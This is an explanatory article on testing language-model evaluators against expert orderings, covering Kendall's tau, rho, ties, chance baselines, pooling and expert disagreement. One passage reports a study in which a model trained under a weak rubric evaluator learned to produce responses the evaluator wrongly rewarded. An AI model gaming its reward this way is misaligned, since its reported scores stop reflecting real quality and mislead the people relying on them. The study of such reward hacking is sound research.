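# Ranking model responses against expert orderings: Kendall's tau, inconsistent pairwise judgements and the effect of rubrics

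## What does ranking responses against an expert ordering measure?

Comparing an evaluator's ranking with an expert ordering is one way to test how well the evaluator, a person or a model, assesses responses. Human experts rank several responses to the same prompt by quality, the evaluator ranks the same responses, and the tester measures how closely the two orders agree. Most evaluators tested this way are language models, which the literature also calls judges. Agreement is usually scored with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for unrelated orders, and −1 for reversed orders.

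In a hypothetical case, a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep the deposit because the paint has faded. A developer collects five responses, a housing lawyer ranks them, and a language model ranks them without seeing the lawyer's ranking.

| Response | Lawyer's place | Model's place |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear, explains how to dispute the charge | 1 | 2 |
| B: correct and clear, no practical steps | 2 | 1 |
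| C: correct, but buried in boilerplate | 3 | 3 |
| D: readable, but avoids the question | 4 | 5 |
| E: readable, and wrong about the law | 5 | 4 |

Five responses form ten pairs. The lawyer's and the model's rankings put eight of these pairs in the same order and differ on two, A versus B and D versus E. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

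The score of 0.6 measures only how well the model's order matches the expert's. Both mistakes lower it equally, although preferring B to A hardly matters and preferring E to D could lose the tenant money. It also doesn't show whether any of the five responses was good enough to send. *RubriX* (2026), which presents a fast evaluator model, reports accuracy (how often the evaluator assigned the exact level that people assigned) separately from rank correlation (how closely its order of the responses matched theirs). The two can differ widely. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific AI agents, three language models put 1,602 runs in nearly the same order but disagreed about how good the runs were. One of the three placed none of the nine competing models at the rubric's 8-point mark.

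### Why evaluators need testing

Language models now grade other models in benchmarks and supply rewards in training, so an evaluator's errors pass into both.

Most leaderboards depend on scoring by language models, according to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026). It cites an engineering benchmark on which the model evaluator's reliability was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while human experts reached 0.74 to 0.82 among themselves. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 human-labelled recordings of AI agents operating Android phones and report that an evaluator that misclassifies 10–15% of them can shift the agents' ranking substantially. Across 30 combinations of model and method, more accurate evaluators also tended to rank the agents more faithfully (a correlation of 0.89). Changing the evaluator can also change the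 result. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. The main evaluator reproduced 12 of the expected results, but only 8 of the 15 held up under every evaluator that assessed them.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses and a reward steers it towards the better ones. When an evaluator supplies the reward, the model learns to produce responses that the evaluator rates highly. No evaluator is necessary where a test case or a rule can check the answer. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with a generative model guided by rubrics. The network being trained also does the judging. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another model, describes an evaluator that compares each response with a fixed reference, and a rubric-based one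 for research reports.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training under GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts, with training under GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. Under the weaker evaluator, the reward rose steeply while the panel's assessment improved much less and then levelled off. The model was learning to produce responses that the evaluator wrongly rewarded. The stronger evaluator reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The paper treats the panel as a better reference, not as the truth.

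### Three ways to ask for a judgement

An evaluator can order responses in three ways. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) defines all three. In pointwise judgement, the evaluator scores each response separately, for example giving A 8 out of 10 before reading B, and sorting the scores gives the order. In pairwise judgement, it sees two responses at a time and chooses the better one, so comparing every pair among five responses takes ten choices. In listwise judgement, it sees the whole set and orders it at once. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) includes a large listwise exercise in which nine assessors, some human and some language models, fully ranked the output of eleven models for each of 137 email subject lines.

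Pointwise scores tend to tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, which left 66.5% of comparisons between similar responses tied. When responses tie, the user may not get the best one. If four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the evaluator gives all four the same score, the user gets a random one, with an average quality of about 0.74.

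Pairwise judgement makes the judge choose between two responses, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, and language models often favour a response because it comes first or second. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each comparison twice with the positions swapped, which doubles the number of calls. Listwise judgement ranks all the responses in a single call. It is also subject to position bias, which was severe in the small models that Wang, Brahman and colleagues examined.

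### Ranking responses and ranking models

The tenant's case is response-level ranking, which orders several responses to one prompt. System-level ranking orders whole models by their results over many prompts. The standard example is *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), in which 48 evaluators scored 63 systems' responses to 500 instructions. The researchers combined each evaluator's scores into a ranking of the systems, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely it matched the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) similarly uses tau to compare rankings from medical specialists' pairwise ratings with rankings from language models' ratings of the same answers.

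An evaluator that judges single responses well may still rank models poorly, and vice versa, because the ranking also depends on whether its errors are random or consistently favour some models. If an evaluator misjudges three responses in ten at random, the errors largely average out over 500 prompts, and its ranking of models may be nearly right. An evaluator that is almost always right but overrates one model's writing style will do well on single responses and still put that model in the wrong place. Gera and colleagues found that the evaluators that were better at judging responses were not always better at ranking systems.

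Agreement pooled over many prompts can also mislead. Landesberg compared GPT-5's scores on responses to 5,000 prompts with reference scores that came with the data (these were not expert orderings). The correlation across all responses was 0.47, which many teams would accept. Among responses to the same prompt, it was 0.27, and the mean tau was 0.26. Some prompts draw better responses from every model, and 81% of the variation in the reference scores lay between prompts. An evaluator whose scores reflect these differences gets a higher pooled correlation without being any better at choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

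Whether the task is to rank responses or systems may even affect which form of judgement works better. When Landesberg had the same GPT-5 compare responses directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and agreement with the reference, counting a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. In *JuStRank*, Gera and colleagues found the reverse for ranking systems. Except with GPT-4o, evaluators did better when they scored each response than when they compared it with another. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because *JuStRank* always made the comparison with one fixed model's response, so the evaluator never saw two competing systems together. Ties on single prompts also probably matter little once 500 prompts are averaged. Still, a tau of 0.8 for ranking 63 systems is not comparable with a tau of 0.26 for ranking responses to one prompt, because they measure different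 things.

### Why the whole order, when one winner would do

Many tests of evaluators ask only for the preferred response, which a guesser picks half the time from a pair and a quarter of the time from four. The full order of four responses is much harder to guess, since only one of the 24 possible orders is right. With five responses, there are 120 possible orders. When Wang and colleagues had thirteen small language models pick the best of four responses, the averages for the three forms of judgement were 17.3%, 21.0% and 19.7%, all below the 25% expected from guessing.

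Tau gives partial credit because an exact match is so rare, but partial credit is easier to get by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five responses, 14 have a tau of 0.6 or higher with the lawyer's order, so a random shuffle would do at least as well as the model did in the tenant's case about one time in nine. A result on one prompt therefore shows very little about how good an evaluator is.

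The stronger reason to want the whole order comes from training. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to one prompt, has an evaluator score them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If four responses score 9, 8, 7 and 6, the adjusted values are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and training makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely. Scoring every response one point too high doesn't change these values. But if the evaluator swaps the two middle responses, training discourages the second-best response and encourages the third-best. A test that checked only whether the evaluator picked the best response would miss this error.

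Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) make this case against winner-take-all tests in *IF-RewardBench*, which introduces a benchmark of 842 instructions with about seven responses each for evaluators to rank. To check whether the results carry over to practical use, they had fifteen evaluators pick the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. The quality of the picks correlated more strongly with the evaluators' standing on *IF-RewardBench* than with their standing on older benchmarks. This supports testing with several responses, but it supports the argument about training less strongly, because the practical task was again to find a single winner.

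Tau also only approximates what GRPO uses, because GRPO responds to the size of the gaps between scores as well as to their order. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes a variant, for tasks without reliable correct answers, that replaces scores with ranks, so only the order matters. The paper acknowledges that, with ranks, a valid solution in a strong group can count as a failure just because others placed higher.

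Responses are hardest to rank correctly once a model has become good. Zhang and colleagues observe that its responses then become similar and their pointwise scores cluster, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9, until the evaluator's random variation is about as large as the real differences. Dividing the scores by their small spread magnifies this noise. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a short proof for the limiting case, in which an evaluator gives every response in the group the same score and so contributes no ranking.

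### Rubrics, and choices that form no ranking

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a prompt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines each criterion as covering a distinct aspect of quality, such as factual correctness or tone. Criteria often have weights, and the total is usually the sum of each criterion's score multiplied by its weight (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026).

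For the tenant's question, a rubric might award 5 points for stating the law correctly, 3 for practical steps and 1 for plain language. Response A earns 9, B earns 6, C earns 5, and D and E earn 1 each. The rubric matches the lawyer's order except at the bottom, where it gives an evasive response and a false one the same score because it doesn't deduct points for misinformation.

Totals of this kind always produce an order, sometimes with ties, because if A's total exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, then A's exceeds C's. An evaluator's preferences are transitive if they have the same property, so that an evaluator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Pairwise judgements may not be transitive, because the evaluator makes each choice separately and may attend to accuracy in one pair and tone in the next. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three fits all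 its choices.

Three responses allow eight patterns of pairwise choices, six of which correspond to a ranking. Five responses allow 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 do. In the rest, the choices contradict one another, so anyone who wants a ranking needs a rule for combining them. Zhang and colleagues count the share of comparisons that each response wins, and Wen and colleagues compute Elo ratings, as in chess. Both rules produce a ranking even when the choices are contradictory.

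## How does Kendall's tau turn two orderings into a score?

Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall proposed in 1938, compares two rankings one pair at a time. A pair of responses is concordant if both rankings put the same response ahead and discordant if they don't. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, n responses and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where the denominator is the number of pairs. In the tenant's case, the lawyer's order A, B, C, D, E and the model's order B, A, C, E, D have eight concordant and two discordant pairs, hence the score of 0.6. The same formula works for any two orders, including two runs of one evaluator.

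D is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one order into the other. Here it takes two swaps, B with A and E with D. With five responses, each swap changes tau by 0.2, so tau can take only eleven values. With four responses, each swap changes it by 1/3.

Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so C + D is the number of pairs. The share of concordant pairs, which is the pairwise accuracy, then equals (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80% therefore describe the same result. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether different language-model judges would rank 18 models alike on *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal questions. One judge's ranking matched the main judge's on 98.69% of the 153 pairs of models, with a tau-b (a version of tau that corrects for ties) of 0.974, and both figures correspond to two discordant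 pairs.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's W

Spearman's rho, the main alternative to tau, works from places instead of pairs. For each response, take the difference d between its places in the two orders, square it, and add up the squares:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

In the tenant's case, A, B, D and E are each one place out and C is in the right place. The squared differences sum to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, while tau for the same two orders is 0.6. Rho is usually further from 0 than tau, so comparing one paper's rho with another's tau tends to make the agreement in the first paper look stronger by comparison. *LEXRUBRIC* compared the main judge's ranking of six models with those of three legal experts and found an average tau-b of 0.800 and an average rho of 0.886.

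Because rho squares the differences, a response far from its place lowers rho more. Had the model ranked the responses A, B, E, C, D, tau would still be 0.6, but E would be two places too high, the sum of squares would be 6, and rho would fall to 0.7. Tau is easier to interpret because it is the probability that the two orders agree on a randomly chosen pair of responses minus the probability that they disagree.

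Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so it depends on how far apart they are as well as on their order. This makes it sensitive to outliers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how to test automatic scorers of machine translation, gives an invented example in which a single extreme point pushes Pearson's correlation to 0.99 while tau is 0.82.

For more than two rankers, such as a panel of experts, the usual measure is Kendall's W. Add up the places that each response received, and let S be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. With m rankers,

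W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Suppose a second lawyer ranks the tenant's responses A, B, E, C, D. Across the two lawyers and the model, the rank totals for A to E are 4, 5, 10, 14 and 12, with a mean of 9. S is 76 and W is 912/1,080, or 0.84, which corresponds to an average rho of 0.77 over the three pairs of rankers.

W runs from 0 to 1, but three people who ordered the responses at random would score one third on average. W is useful for measuring how far a panel agrees. It is less suitable for testing an evaluator, because the formula treats the model as one more member of the panel. It makes more sense to compute tau between the model and each expert separately and average the results.

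### Errors at the top of the order

Because tau counts all pairs equally, the orders B, C, A, D, E and A, B, E, C, D both score 0.6, with two discordant pairs each, but only the second puts the best response, A, first. Of the 120 possible orders, nine score 0.6. Five of these put A first, three put it second and one puts it third. An evaluator that puts A first but reverses the other four responses scores −0.2.

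Tau also doesn't depend on how much better one response is than another. The four responses in the earlier example have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. An evaluator that swaps the top two gets a tau of 0.67, but its first choice has a quality of 0.70, which is worse than the average of 0.74 for a random pick. An evaluator that puts the best response first but reverses the other three gets a tau of 0, even though it gives the user the best response.

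For this reason Landesberg prefers to report recovery, which is the gain over a random pick divided by the gain a perfect pick would bring. Recovery in the two cases is −27% and 100%. In the test of GPT-5, with four responses per prompt, recovery was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The simplest remedy is top-1 agreement, the share of prompts on which the evaluator and the expert rank the same response first. It can rank evaluators differently from tau. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for 700 questions. They scored eight responses to each question with those rubrics and with expert-written ones, then compared the resulting orders. GPT-5.2's rubrics had a slightly higher tau-b than those of a small model trained for the task (0.352 against 0.340) but much lower top-1 agreement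 (21.8% against 32.1%).

Part of that gap may come from ties. Under the paper's rule, a rubric fails on a question if it ties any worse response with the best one. DeepSeek-V3.2's rubrics passed on 6.0% of the questions, whereas picking one of the eight responses at random would pass on at least 12.5%. A pass rate that far below chance, together with a positive tau-b of 0.23, suggests that ties for first place caused more of the failures than wrong choices did.

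Top-1 agreement ignores everything below first place, while top-weighted coefficients use the whole order but give more weight to errors near the top. These coefficients come mostly from the study of search engines, where lists are long and few people read to the end. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) describes how two such lists can look almost identical at the top and still have quite a low tau. Its index extends the AP (average precision) correlation of Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson to rankings with ties.

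For each response below first place in the evaluator's order, AP correlation takes the share of the responses above it that the experts also rank above it. The score is twice the average of these shares, minus 1. A mistake near the top lowers the score more because the shares there are based on fewer responses. For the order A, B, E, C, D, the shares are 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score is 0.71.

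*Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists several other versions. In one, by Maturi and Abdelfattah, place i is worth wⁱ, with w between 0 and 1, and the coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two orderings' values. If w is 1/2, first place is worth 1/2, second 1/4 and third 1/8. Three orders with the same tau then score as follows.

| Evaluator's order | Tau | Rho | AP correlation | Place values with w = ½ |
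|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, E, D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| B, C, A, D, E | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A, B, E, C, D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Both top-weighted measures favour the order that puts A first. They disagree about the other two because w = ½ penalises A's fall to third place much more than a fall to second, while AP correlation subtracts one whole share for either. The tester is also free to choose w, and the last column approaches rho as w approaches 1. A tester who picks w after seeing the results can change which evaluator looks better. AP correlation also depends on which list is the reference. If B, C, A, D, E were the expert's order and A, B, C, D, E the evaluator's, AP correlation would be 0.25 instead of 0.50. Reporting plain tau next to top-1 agreement avoids these choices, and readers can interpret both without a formula.

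### Ties and partial expert orders

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and the versions of tau differ in what they do with it. Let V be the number of pairs that only the evaluator tied and X the number that only the expert tied. Plain tau, also known as tau-a, keeps every pair in the denominator. Kendall added tau-b in 1945:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + X)(C + D + V))

The first factor under the root is the number of pairs the evaluator separated, and the second is the number the expert separated. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out all tied pairs and equals (C − D)/(C + D).

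Suppose the model ties D and E and otherwise reproduces the lawyer's order. There are nine concordant pairs, no discordant ones, and one pair that only the model tied. Plain tau is 9/10 = 0.90. Tau-b is 9/√(9 × 10) = 0.95. Gamma is 9/9 = 1, the same as for an exact match.

With one tie the differences are small. With many they can change the conclusion. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 was right on 67.6% of the pairs in which neither it nor the reference had a tie, and on 55.2% if each unresolved tie counts as half right. On tau's scale, these become about 0.35 and 0.10. The published mean tau-b, 0.26, lies between them. (The first two figures pool the pairs from all prompts, so the comparison is rough.)

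Ties also mean that pairwise accuracy can't be calculated from tau alone. *GenRubric* counts a pair as correct only if the generated rubric and the expert rubric give the same result for it (higher, lower or tied). By that definition, Qwen3-Max's rubrics had an accuracy of 42.7% and a tau-b of 0.26. Without ties, a tau-b of 0.26 would correspond to an accuracy of 63%.

Experts leave pairs unordered too, and how to score the resulting partial order depends on why they did so. Suppose the lawyer doesn't rank A against B, and the model again answers B, A, C, E, D. Nine ordered pairs remain, eight concordant and one discordant. If the lawyer never compared A with B, or couldn't decide between them, it makes sense to drop the pair, which gives 7/9 = 0.78. Plain tau keeps the pair in the denominator and gives 0.70, while tau-b gives 0.74.

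If the lawyer meant that A and B are equally good, however, the model was wrong to prefer B, and none of these three formulas counts that as an error. Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that does. It counts the concordant pairs and the pairs that both the lawyer and the model tied, then divides by the total number of pairs, so the model gets 8/10.

In their example, human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic scorer ties the same four translations but swaps the last two, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives six different scores that never contradict the human order, but it misses all six tied pairs. Tau-b is almost the same for both (0.78 and 0.77), and gamma is higher for the second (0.78 and 1.00). Tie-aware accuracy is 93% for the first and 60% for the second.

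Ties are common where responses are good. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, 53% of the pairs had equal error counts from expert translators, mostly because neither translation contained an error. The annual Workshop on Machine Translation, which supplied the data, has changed its formula for tau several times. In some years a tie by the automatic scorer counted as an error, in others it only enlarged the denominator, and in 2013 tied pairs were excluded.

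The formula determines whether an evaluator gains by declaring a tie. Suppose the expert's order has no ties, and the model is right about eight pairs but can't tell A from B or D from E. It can tie both pairs or toss a coin for each.

| Scoring rule | Model ties both pairs | Model guesses both, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tau | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tau-b | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Gamma | 1.00 | 0.80 |
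| Tau with ties counted as errors | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The model has the same information in every cell of this table. Tying and guessing are equivalent only under plain tau. Under gamma, the model should tie whenever it is uncertain, while under the last rule it should tie only if it expects the expert to tie as well.

There is a bigger loophole when an evaluator gives every response to a prompt the same score. Tau-b is then undefined (0/0), and in practice testers leave the prompt out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues tested the effect of this by sorting the scores of a leading automatic scorer, Metric-X, into equal-width buckets. With only a few buckets, close scores merged, many of the difficult sentences dropped out, and the average tau-b over the remaining ones rose by a large margin, although the scorer itself was unchanged. *GenRubric* and many other tests also exclude undefined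 values.

Counting an undefined tau as 0 closes the loophole, but it penalises an evaluator for tying responses that the expert also tied. Tie-aware accuracy is always defined, but it disadvantages scorers that rarely produce exact ties, so Deutsch and colleagues combine it with a calibration step that turns small score differences into ties. A mean tau-b is hard to interpret unless the tester reports how many prompts it includes.

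### What a guesser scores

Random orderings of the responses have an average tau of 0, but individual scores vary widely. The 24 possible orders of four responses divide as follows.

| Discordant pairs | Tau | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 6 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 5 |
| 5 | −0.67 | 3 |
| 6 | −1.00 | 1 |

A guesser therefore scores 0.67 or better on one prompt in six. In general, the variance of tau for random orders without ties is

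2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

For four responses the variance is 26/108, or 0.24, so the standard deviation is about 0.49. The standard deviation falls to 0.41 for five responses, 0.29 for eight, and 0.09 for the 63 systems that Gera and colleagues ranked. A single tau can therefore be informative about a ranking of systems but almost worthless for a ranking of responses.

The ten pairs among five responses provide fewer than ten independent observations, because an order that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. For a random order, tau has a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.32 if the pairs were ten independent coin tosses. Counting every pair as a separate observation therefore makes error bars too narrow, so they should be based on variation between prompts.

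With five responses to one prompt, tau must be at least 0.8 to rule out guessing at the conventional 5% level. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders score that high. With four responses, only the perfect order is rare enough (1 in 24), and with three, even a perfect order comes up by chance one time in six. A low score is also inconclusive, because the lawyer may have hesitated over two neighbouring responses, and with five responses, swapping those two changes tau by 0.2.

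Averaging tau over more prompts reduces the effect of chance. The standard error of the mean tau is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For random guessing with four responses per prompt, it is 0.049 over 100 prompts and 0.022 over 500. A mean tau of 0.10 over 100 prompts is therefore only about two standard errors above 0.

Telling two evaluators apart takes more data. If each has a standard deviation of 0.49 and their errors are independent, it takes about 770 prompts for a difference of 0.05 in mean tau to reach two standard errors. Testing both on the same prompts usually reduces that number, since some prompts are hard for both.

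Real evaluators don't have exactly the guesser's standard deviation, so it is safer to estimate the error from the data. Landesberg resampled the original 5,000 prompts with replacement 1,000 times and recomputed the results each time. GPT-5's mean tau-b was 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.28, so it was clearly better than guessing but still far from reproducing the reference order.

Random orderings have an average tau of 0, but crude rules can score higher. If experts tend to prefer longer responses, sorting by length will produce a positive tau without assessing quality.

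### Averaging over prompts or pooling

There are several ways to compute tau over many prompts, and the choice can reverse the result. The usual method is to compute tau for each prompt and average the values. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) averages per-prompt accuracy, rho and tau-b by default, and *GenRubric* does the same. Deutsch and colleagues call this method group-by-item, to distinguish it from no grouping, which computes a single tau over the scores for all responses to all prompts.

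Ranking the responses to all prompts in a single list adds pairs of responses to different prompts, which no user has to choose between. For example, experts score two responses to one prompt 9 and 8, and two responses to another 3 and 2. An evaluator gives the same responses 8 and 9, then 2 and 3. It reverses the expert order on both prompts, so the average of the per-prompt taus is −1. In the single list, the four cross-prompt pairs are concordant and only two pairs are discordant, so tau is +0.33.

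The distortion grows with the number of prompts. With 100 prompts of this kind, each at its own level of quality, the single list contains 19,800 concordant cross-prompt pairs and 100 discordant within-prompt pairs. Tau is then 0.99, even though the evaluator always prefers the worse response. Landesberg's gap between the pooled and the within-prompt correlation is a milder case of the same effect.

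A tester can also pool only pairs of responses to the same prompt, adding up C and D over the whole test before dividing. If every prompt has the same number of responses and there are no ties, this gives the same result as averaging the separate taus. When the number of responses varies, prompts with more responses get more weight, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Suppose an evaluator orders three responses perfectly on one prompt and gets a tau of 0 on another prompt with eight responses. The average is 0.5, but pooling gives 17 concordant and 14 discordant pairs, for a tau of 0.10. Averaging seems the better default if each prompt stands for one user's question. Pooling is easier to defend when partial expert orders leave some prompts with only one or two usable pairs, because averaging gives those prompts the same weight as prompts with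 a full order.

Neither method makes results from different benchmarks comparable, because tau depends heavily on how far apart the responses are in quality. Landesberg had GPT-5 choose directly between two responses that it had scored equally. GPT-5 was right 66.3% of the time when the reference scores were close and 94.1% of the time when they were far apart. When Chen and colleagues repeated the *GenRubric* comparison with only the three responses that the expert rubric scored highest on each question, the tau-b of GPT-5.2's rubrics fell from 0.352 to 0.155.

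Conversely, a benchmark can raise every evaluator's tau by including bad responses. If the developer in the tenant's case adds a sixth response of gibberish, and the lawyer and the model both put it last, there are 13 concordant pairs and still two discordant ones. Tau rises from 0.60 to 0.73, although the model is no better at ordering the original five.

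## Where do expert orderings come from, and how far do experts agree?

The most direct way to make a reference order is to have an expert read all the responses and rank them. This is demanding when the responses are long. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had business experts rank six responses of about 7,500 words each, so an expert had to remember the first one some 40,000 words later. Experts may also have to choose between responses they think are equally good. A ranking doesn't include reasons, so nobody can tell whether a response was placed low because of a serious mistake or a matter of taste.

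Sorting responses by their rubric scores shows why each one ranks where it does, but the order depends on which criteria the rubric contains and how it weights them. With the tenant's rubric, for example, the evasive response and the false one got the same score.

Pairwise choices are easier for the expert, and several experts can share the work. But the combined choices can conflict even if every expert is consistent. For example, if three lawyers rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

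Testers can also set the order in advance by writing responses of different quality, as *JudgmentBench* does. This avoids disagreement between experts but assumes that the version meant to be better really is. For 33 of the *EuroExec* questions, the experts who wrote the questions also wrote ideal answers, and two other experts ranked each answer blind among the models' responses. They put the expert's answer first in 49 of the 66 rankings (74%), so a reference order that always placed it first would have contradicted the other 17.

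### EuroExec

*EuroExec* shows how much the method of ranking matters compared with the choice of expert. Its 47 experts, who work in finance, marketing, business and product management, wrote 413 questions about European business decisions based on cases from their own careers. Six models answered every question. Two experts in the relevant field then assessed each response without knowing which model had produced it. Each expert

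- scored the response from 1 to 5 on five attributes, such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules,
- marked 5 to 10 requirements on a checklist by the question's author as hit, partial or miss, and
- ranked the six responses by preference.

This took about five hours per question for each expert, and more than 4,000 hours in total. Arnal and colleagues turned the rubric scores and checklists into rankings and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

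| Rankings compared | Tau |
|---|---|
| Same expert: direct ranking and rubric | 0.77 |
| Same expert: direct ranking and checklist | 0.67 |
| Same expert: rubric and checklist | 0.68 |
| Two experts: direct rankings | 0.34 |
| Two experts: rubrics | 0.35 |
| Two experts: checklists | 0.43 |

A tau of 0.34 means that two experts order about 10 of the 15 pairs the same way. This is far from full agreement but well above chance, since the mean tau of random orderings over 413 questions would have a standard error of only 0.017. Tau is higher between the three assessments that one expert made of the same responses, but one overall impression may have influenced all three. The higher values therefore don't show that the expert would give the same ranking a month later.

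Agreement between experts was highest with the checklists, but the checklists matched an expert's own preferences less well than the rubric did. Specific questions probably leave less room for individual judgement, but they miss some of what makes an expert prefer a response.

The experts' assessments still separated the six models clearly when averaged over all the questions. The best model, Fable 5, met the passing standard on 56.9% of the questions and the weakest, Mistral Large, on 18.4%. Arnal and colleagues estimate that 150 questions would have been enough to establish this order.

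They also had a language model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, complete the same three assessments. Its tau with individual experts was 0.47 for direct rankings, 0.48 for rubrics and 0.51 for checklists, so it agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues call this an artifact, because the model scored the best responses too high and the weakest too low. But stretching the scores doesn't change their order, so it can't raise tau by itself. Errors by the experts are a more likely explanation.

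### The limit that expert error sets

Suppose there is a true order, and the evaluator orders a share p of the pairs correctly and the expert a share q. Assume that these rates are the same for every pair and that the evaluator's errors are independent of the expert's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, and tau is twice the share of agreements minus 1:

observed tau = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

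The evaluator's tau against the true order is 2p − 1 and the expert's is 2q − 1, so the observed tau is their product, (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If two equally good experts have a tau of 0.49 with each other, each has a tau of √0.49 = 0.70 against the true order and gets 85% of the pairs right. A perfect evaluator would score 0.70 against either of them. A human score on the same test, such as the one for *IF-RewardBench*, is therefore a fairer comparison than a perfect score of 1.

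*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper limit on a classifier's performance. Under the assumptions above, the limit is the square root of that agreement, which is higher. An evaluator with a true tau of 0.75 would score 0.53 against one expert, more than the 0.49 between two experts, because it makes fewer mistakes than a single expert. It would still make more mistakes than a panel of three experts voting on each pair, whose majority would be right 94% of the time, for a tau of 0.88.

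Comparing an evaluator's agreement with a panel to the agreement between single experts is misleading. A fourth, equally good expert would score 0.70 × 0.88 = 0.61 against the panel's majority but only 0.49 against each member. In *EuroExec*, DeepSeek's direct rankings had a tau of 0.54 with the average of the two experts and 0.47 with individual experts, and the 0.47 is the figure to compare with 0.34.

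For these rankings, the formula gives each expert a true tau of √0.34 = 0.58 and DeepSeek a true tau of 0.47/0.58 = 0.81. An evaluator could have gained much of DeepSeek's large apparent advantage without assessing the responses. The experts' average places ranged from 2.13 for Fable 5 to 4.87 for Mistral Large. These averages are enough to calculate that ranking the six models in this order on every question would give an average Spearman's rho of 0.52 with the experts' rankings. The corresponding tau is probably about 0.4, which, like DeepSeek's 0.47, is higher than the 0.34 between experts. DeepSeek may have done well partly by recognising the generally stronger models from their style or thoroughness.

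The formula fails if the evaluator and the expert tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so close that everyone guesses. Two experts then agree on 75% of the pairs, for a tau of 0.50. The formula would put each expert's tau against the true ordering at 0.71, but it is 0.50. A perfect evaluator would therefore also score only 0.50 against either expert, so the limit proposed in 2016 is exactly right in this case.

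Shared biases also lead experts and models to make the same errors. If both overrate long, confident responses, they agree more than their accuracy warrants. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, describe this as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations. Adding more language models doesn't solve the problem, because their errors are correlated too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes. If all pairs of judges are equally correlated, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

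### How many experts per prompt

A tester with a fixed budget can have many experts assess a few prompts or a few experts assess many. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice by simulation. They fitted simulated human labels to five datasets, including toxic comments and chatbot conversations rated for safety. Model A gave each label as often as people did, while model B's answers contained added noise, so A was better by design. They then varied the number of items and labels per item to see when a statistical test would reliably favour A.

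*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. On every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, usually with more than ten per item.

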